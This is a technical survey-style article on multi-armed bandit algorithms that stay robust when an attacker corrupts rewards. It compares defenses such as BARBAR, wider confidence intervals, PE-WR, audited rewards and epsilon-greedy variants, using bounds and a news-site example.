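The pull count cancels, so an arm the learner rarely pulls is as safe as one it pulls often. Allowing for random variation, Gupta and colleagues prove a bound of $2C_m/N$ plus a noise term.

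The calculation fails if the attacker sees which arm was pulled before changing the reward. Suppose the learner pulls some arm 1,000 times in an epoch of 100,000 rounds, and the attacker can change rewards by a total of 1,000. A weak attacker, which must choose each change before seeing the arm, shifts that arm's average reward by about 0.01. A strong attacker can make all its changes on those 1,000 pulls and shift the average by 1.

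The kind of attacker a real site faces isn't always obvious. Lykouris and colleagues motivate their model with click fraud, in which a bot keeps triggering a rival's ad and never clicks. But such a bot can see the ad before deciding whether to click, which is the strong attacker's advantage.

BARBAR's guarantee is also uninformative for short runs. With $\delta=0.05$ and a planned run of a million readers, its formulas give the two articles on the news site equal exposure throughout, because the algorithm can't yet act on a click rate difference as small as 0.05. The equal split loses about 25,000 clicks even without an attack.

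Researchers have since designed learners that are robust to corrupted feedback in related problems. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists learners for arms linked by a graph, for pairwise comparisons and for several cooperating learners. It adds one for cascading bandits, where the learner shows a ranked list and the user clicks on the first attractive item.

### Widening the confidence intervals

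A learner that can't hide its choices can still allow for tampering when it reads its data. If the perturbations total at most $C$, they can move the average of an arm with $N$ pulls by at most $C/N$. The learner therefore adds that amount to the usual confidence interval. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, analyze an elimination algorithm that does this for rewards between 0 and 1. Its intervals extend

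$$w(N)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{N}}+\frac CN$$

to each side of the recorded average. The learner pulls all surviving arms in turn and drops an arm when its average is more than $2w(N)$ below the highest.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every true mean lies inside its interval, whatever the attacker does within the budget. The best arm then survives, because for any other surviving arm $j$

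$$\hat\mu_{\text{best}}\ge\mu^*-w(N)\ge\mu_j-w(N)\ge\hat\mu_j-2w(N).$$

Write $d_i=\mu^*-\mu_i$ for how far arm $i$ falls short of the best arm. (The learner can't use the gap $\Delta_i$, because it doesn't know the target.) By the same reasoning, the learner has dropped arm $i$ once $4w(N)<d_i$. Both parts of $w(N)$ are small enough after about

$$N=\frac{64\log(2KT/\delta)}{d_i^2}+\frac{8C}{d_i}$$

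pulls. Each pull loses $d_i$, so the attack adds at most about $8C$ to the regret per arm, however small $d_i$ is. With $\delta=K/T$, the total regret is

$$O\Bigl(\sum_{i:\,d_i>0}\frac{\log T}{d_i}+KC\Bigr).$$

Lykouris and colleagues had already proposed this algorithm for weak attackers, but their analysis left a factor of $1/d_i$ on the corruption term.

This protection lowers the learner's reward even if nobody attacks. The table gives how often the learner would show the celebrity item to the news site's first million readers, with $\delta=0.05$ and each item's observed average equal to its true mean except for the attacker's changes.

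| Budget $C$ the learner allows for | Showings without an attack | Showings if an attacker spends all of $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1,250 | 105,000 | 138,000 |
| 5,000 | 292,000 | 409,000 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

In the last row, the learner can't separate the articles within a million readers, so it alternates between them to the end.

An attacker limited to valid clicks could control UCB on this site by erasing about 1,240 of them, which would lose the site about 49,400 clicks in total. A learner that widens its confidence intervals to allow for 1,250 erased clicks loses about 6,900 clicks under attack and 5,300 without one, compared with about 500 for UCB without an attack. If that attack were the only threat, the learner with wider intervals would lose fewer clicks on average than UCB when the probability of attack exceeded about one in ten.

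If the learner sets its budget for corrupted rewards too low, an attacker who exceeds it may make the learner drop the best arm permanently.

The term $KC$ is unavoidable against a strong attacker. To prove this, Wang, Liu and colleagues consider $K$ possible problems without noise. In each, a different arm gives a small reward $\epsilon$ and the rest give nothing. The attacker changes every reward to 0 and can do so for $C/\epsilon$ pulls of the good arm. After $\frac K2\cdot\frac C\epsilon$ rounds, at least half the arms have had no more than $C/\epsilon$ pulls, so the good arm may still be hidden among them. By then the learner has lost about $\epsilon$ in nearly every round, or order $KC$ in total. A weak attacker would have to use $\epsilon$ of its budget in every round to hide the same arm, so the same total budget would cause only about $C$ in regret.

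### When the learner doesn't know the budget

A learner seldom knows how much an attacker will change its rewards in total. It can be designed to tolerate a total change of $C=\sqrt{T/K}$. Its regret is then about $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for any attack within that limit, but it may be linear for a larger attack.

Wang, Liu and colleagues give two algorithms that degrade more gradually. PE-WR, short for phase elimination with wide confidence radius, works in phases that double in length. It starts with an allowance of at most $\sqrt{T/K}$ and later halves it from phase to phase. Eventually the allowance may fall below the attacker's true budget, and the learner may then drop the best arm. By that time the phases are long, so the attacker can shift averages only slightly, and some surviving arm must be nearly as good. The regret is at most

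$$\widetilde O\bigl(\sqrt{KT}+KC^2\bigr),$$

where $\widetilde O$ hides logarithmic factors.

Their other algorithm, MS-SE-WR, runs about $\log_2T$ copies of a wide-interval learner, with allowances of 2, 4, 8 and so on. A model-selection algorithm chooses which copy to follow, and the regret is $\widetilde O(KC\sqrt T)$ or $\widetilde O(\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3})$ depending on the model-selection algorithm used. For a fixed number of arms, the second bound is sublinear for budgets $C$ up to nearly $T^{2/3}$, while PE-WR's bound becomes linear once $C$ reaches $\sqrt T$.

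The corruption term in PE-WR's bound is squared because low-regret learners are generally vulnerable to attack. If a learner's regret without an attack is of order $\sqrt T$, some attack with a budget of order $\sqrt T$ makes its regret linear in $T$. A bound of the form $\sqrt T+C^\beta$ must therefore reach order $T$ at $C=\sqrt T$, which requires $\beta\ge2$. For the same reason, no learner facing a strong attacker can match BARBAR's combination of logarithmic clean regret and a corruption term that is a fixed power of $C$.

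The experiments used ten arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and means from 0.9 down to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. The attacker used the 2018 attack on UCB, with a randomly chosen target, until its budget of 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000 ran out. Each run lasted 200,000 rounds, and the results are averages over ten runs.

The algorithms that knew the budget and used wider intervals kept sublinear regret, while UCB, ordinary elimination and an earlier algorithm for weak attackers did poorly under attack. When the budget was unknown, the layered algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues did well without an attack, fell behind at a budget of 6,000 and failed at 9,000. PE-WR still worked at 6,000, but only MS-SE-WR kept its regret sublinear at 9,000.

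These results are encouraging but don't test the guarantees for unknown budgets. At $C=3{,}000$, the smallest of the three bounds is about 590,000 before constants and logarithms, nearly three times the number of rounds. The attack was also designed for UCB, and one tailored to the new algorithms might do more damage.

### Checking some of the rewards

Wider confidence intervals only limit how much the learner trusts its data. Rangi and colleagues instead let the learner check the true reward in some rounds, through a secure channel or an audit. They show that on the order of $\log T$ checks over $T$ rounds are enough to restore logarithmic regret, even if the attacker can alter every unchecked reward.

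Their simplest method, Secure-ETC, is an explore-then-commit algorithm. The learner explores until it has identified the best arm with probability at least $1-1/T$, and checks every reward while doing so. It then pulls that arm for the rest of the run and ignores the recorded rewards, so further tampering has no effect. The expected regret and number of checks are

$$O\Bigl(\sum_{i:\,d_i>0}\frac{\log T}{d_i}\Bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad O\Bigl(\sum_{i:\,d_i>0}\frac{\log T}{d_i^2}\Bigr).$$

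A logarithmic number of checks can still be large when the arms' mean rewards are close. Suppose the news site explores with the elimination rule above, without the $C/N$ term and with $\delta=1/T$. If each article's average reward equals its true mean, the site settles on the flood report after showing each article about 46,000 times, so it has to check about 93,000 rewards out of a million. It would also miss any later change in what readers want, because it no longer looks at their clicks.

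Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring until the run ends. Rangi and colleagues therefore add Secure-UCB, which builds the checks into UCB and keeps learning throughout, with bounds of the same order. They also prove that substantially fewer checks are not enough. If the number of checks grows only like $(\log T)^{1-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha>0$, an attacker can push the regret above order $\log T$.

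These bounds treat the differences between arms as fixed. If the learner can afford only $B$ checks, an unlimited attacker can cause regret of at least order

$$T\sqrt{K/B}$$

on some problem. The reason is that $B/K$ checks per arm determine each mean only to within about $\sqrt{K/B}$. If two arms are closer than that, the learner may pick the worse one and lose the difference in every round. To get this worst-case regret down to $\sqrt{KT}$, as a good learner achieves without an attacker, it would need about $T$ checks. If a check costs as much as one unit of regret, the best compromise still costs at least order $T^{2/3}$ in total, or about 10,000 for a million rounds before constants.

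A small number of checks is more effective when the attacker's budget is also limited. Secure-BARBAR uses its checks first, then keeps each arm's later estimates within a fixed distance of the average of that arm's checked rewards. For fixed $K$, a weak attacker with budget $C$ can then add only about $\min\{C,\,T/\sqrt B\}$ to the regret, up to logarithmic factors. Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar result for strong attackers, which requires the learner to know $C$.

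### Settling for a share of the best reward

Zuo takes a different approach and gives up on sublinear regret. The aim is a *competitive ratio* of $1-\varepsilon$, which means that the learner collects at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,T\mu^*-o(T)$$

in true mean reward, for a small $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance. Two simple rules achieve this with probability at least $1-1/T$ for large enough $T$, as long as the attacker's budget is $o(T)$. The learner doesn't need to know the budget.

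One rule, the *smoothed response*, is epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration rate of $\varepsilon$. It pulls the arm with the highest recorded average most of the time and every other arm with probability $\varepsilon/K$. By round $t$, every arm has had at least about $\varepsilon t/(2K)$ pulls, so an attacker with budget $C$ can shift any arm's average by at most about $2KC/(\varepsilon t)$. Once this shift is well below the difference between the arms' means, the learner identifies the best arm. If $C$ is $o(T)$, this happens after a fraction of the $T$ rounds that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

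At any particular $T$, the share may be large. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the news site shows the flood report to at least 5% of readers, and the attacker has to cancel an advantage of 0.05 clicks each time. A budget of 1,250 lasts for about 500,000 readers. After a million readers, the site has lost about 25,000 of its 100,000 possible clicks, so its ratio is 0.75 rather than 0.9. The wide-interval learner with the right allowance lost only 6,900 clicks. But the smoothed learner recovers by itself once the attacker's budget runs out, whatever the size of that budget.

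Zuo's other rule, the *quantal response*, pulls arm $i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda\hat\mu_i/\hat\mu_{\max})$, where $\hat\mu_{\max}$ is the highest recorded average. It explores promising arms more than poor ones, so an attacker can suppress an arm by making it look poor. The proof sets $\lambda=2K/\varepsilon$, which is 40 for two arms and $\varepsilon=0.1$. If the attacker erases the first few clicks on the flood report, the site then shows it to each reader with probability about $4\times10^{-18}$. The guarantee still holds for large enough $T$, but that requires more readers than any site will ever have. The algorithm as printed uses a much smaller value, $2\ln(K/\varepsilon)$, which explores more but can miss the guaranteed ratio when $\varepsilon$ is small.

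Zuo tested both rules on two arms with means of 0.5 and 0.2 for 100,000 rounds. The attacker changed every 1 from the better arm to 0 until it had made 1,000 changes. Learners that explored more found the better arm sooner but lost more reward in the long run. The exploration rate matters so much because the better arm's observed average passes 0.2 only after about 3,300 pulls. A learner that gives that arm 5% of the rounds needs about 67,000 rounds to pull it that many times, which is two-thirds of the run.

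No learner can do fundamentally better by this measure. Zuo shows that for every algorithm, there is a fixed $\varepsilon>0$ and an attack with a sublinear budget that prevents the algorithm's ratio from staying above $1-\varepsilon$.

### What resistance costs

These defenses are compatible with the finding that every low-regret learner is vulnerable, because each one either gives up some reward on clean runs or relies on extra information. The amount of reward given up for resistance follows from the earlier example of two news sites with identical records, one poisoned and one where nobody wants to read the flood report. The learner shows that report equally often on both, so showing it more often to resist the poisoning also means showing it more often where nobody wants it.

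Each of those showings loses 0.05 clicks on the clean version of the site and requires the attacker to erase 0.1 clicks on the poisoned version. A learner that can withstand 5,000 erased clicks must therefore accept losing about 2,500 when nobody is attacking.

The table lists the attack budget each defense can withstand and its regret without an attack. It leaves out logarithmic factors, except in $\log T$ itself, and treats $K$ and the differences between arms as fixed.

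| Defense | Attacker | Budget it withstands | Regret without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | weak | $o(T)$ | $\log T$ |
| Wider intervals, allowance $C$ (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | strong | $C$ | $\log T+C$ |
| PE-WR (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | strong | below $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| MS-SE-WR, more tolerant version (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | strong | below $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
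| Smoothed response (Zuo) | strong | $o(T)$, for a ratio of $1-\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon T$ |
| Secure-ETC (Rangi and colleagues) | strong | any | $\log T$, plus order $\log T$ checks |

Against a strong attacker, a learner can avoid the trade-off only by checking rewards. A checked reward from the flood report averages 0.1 on the poisoned site and 0 on the clean one, so the learner can tell the two sites apart. BARBAR avoids the trade-off without checking only because a weak attacker has to use up some of its attack budget in every round, including those in which the learner shows the other article.

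Ordinary UCB gives far less protection than its regret on clean runs would allow. On the version of the site where nobody wants the flood report, UCB shows it about 12,400 times in a million and loses 620 clicks. By the exchange rate above, an attacker could be forced to change the recorded rewards by up to 1,240 in total, yet one who can record any number needs to change them by less than 6. Rejecting rewards other than 0 and 1 raises the required change to the full 1,240 without losing the site any more clicks on clean runs. To raise it further, the site has to show the flood report more often, even though nobody seems to want it, or pay to check the clicks.
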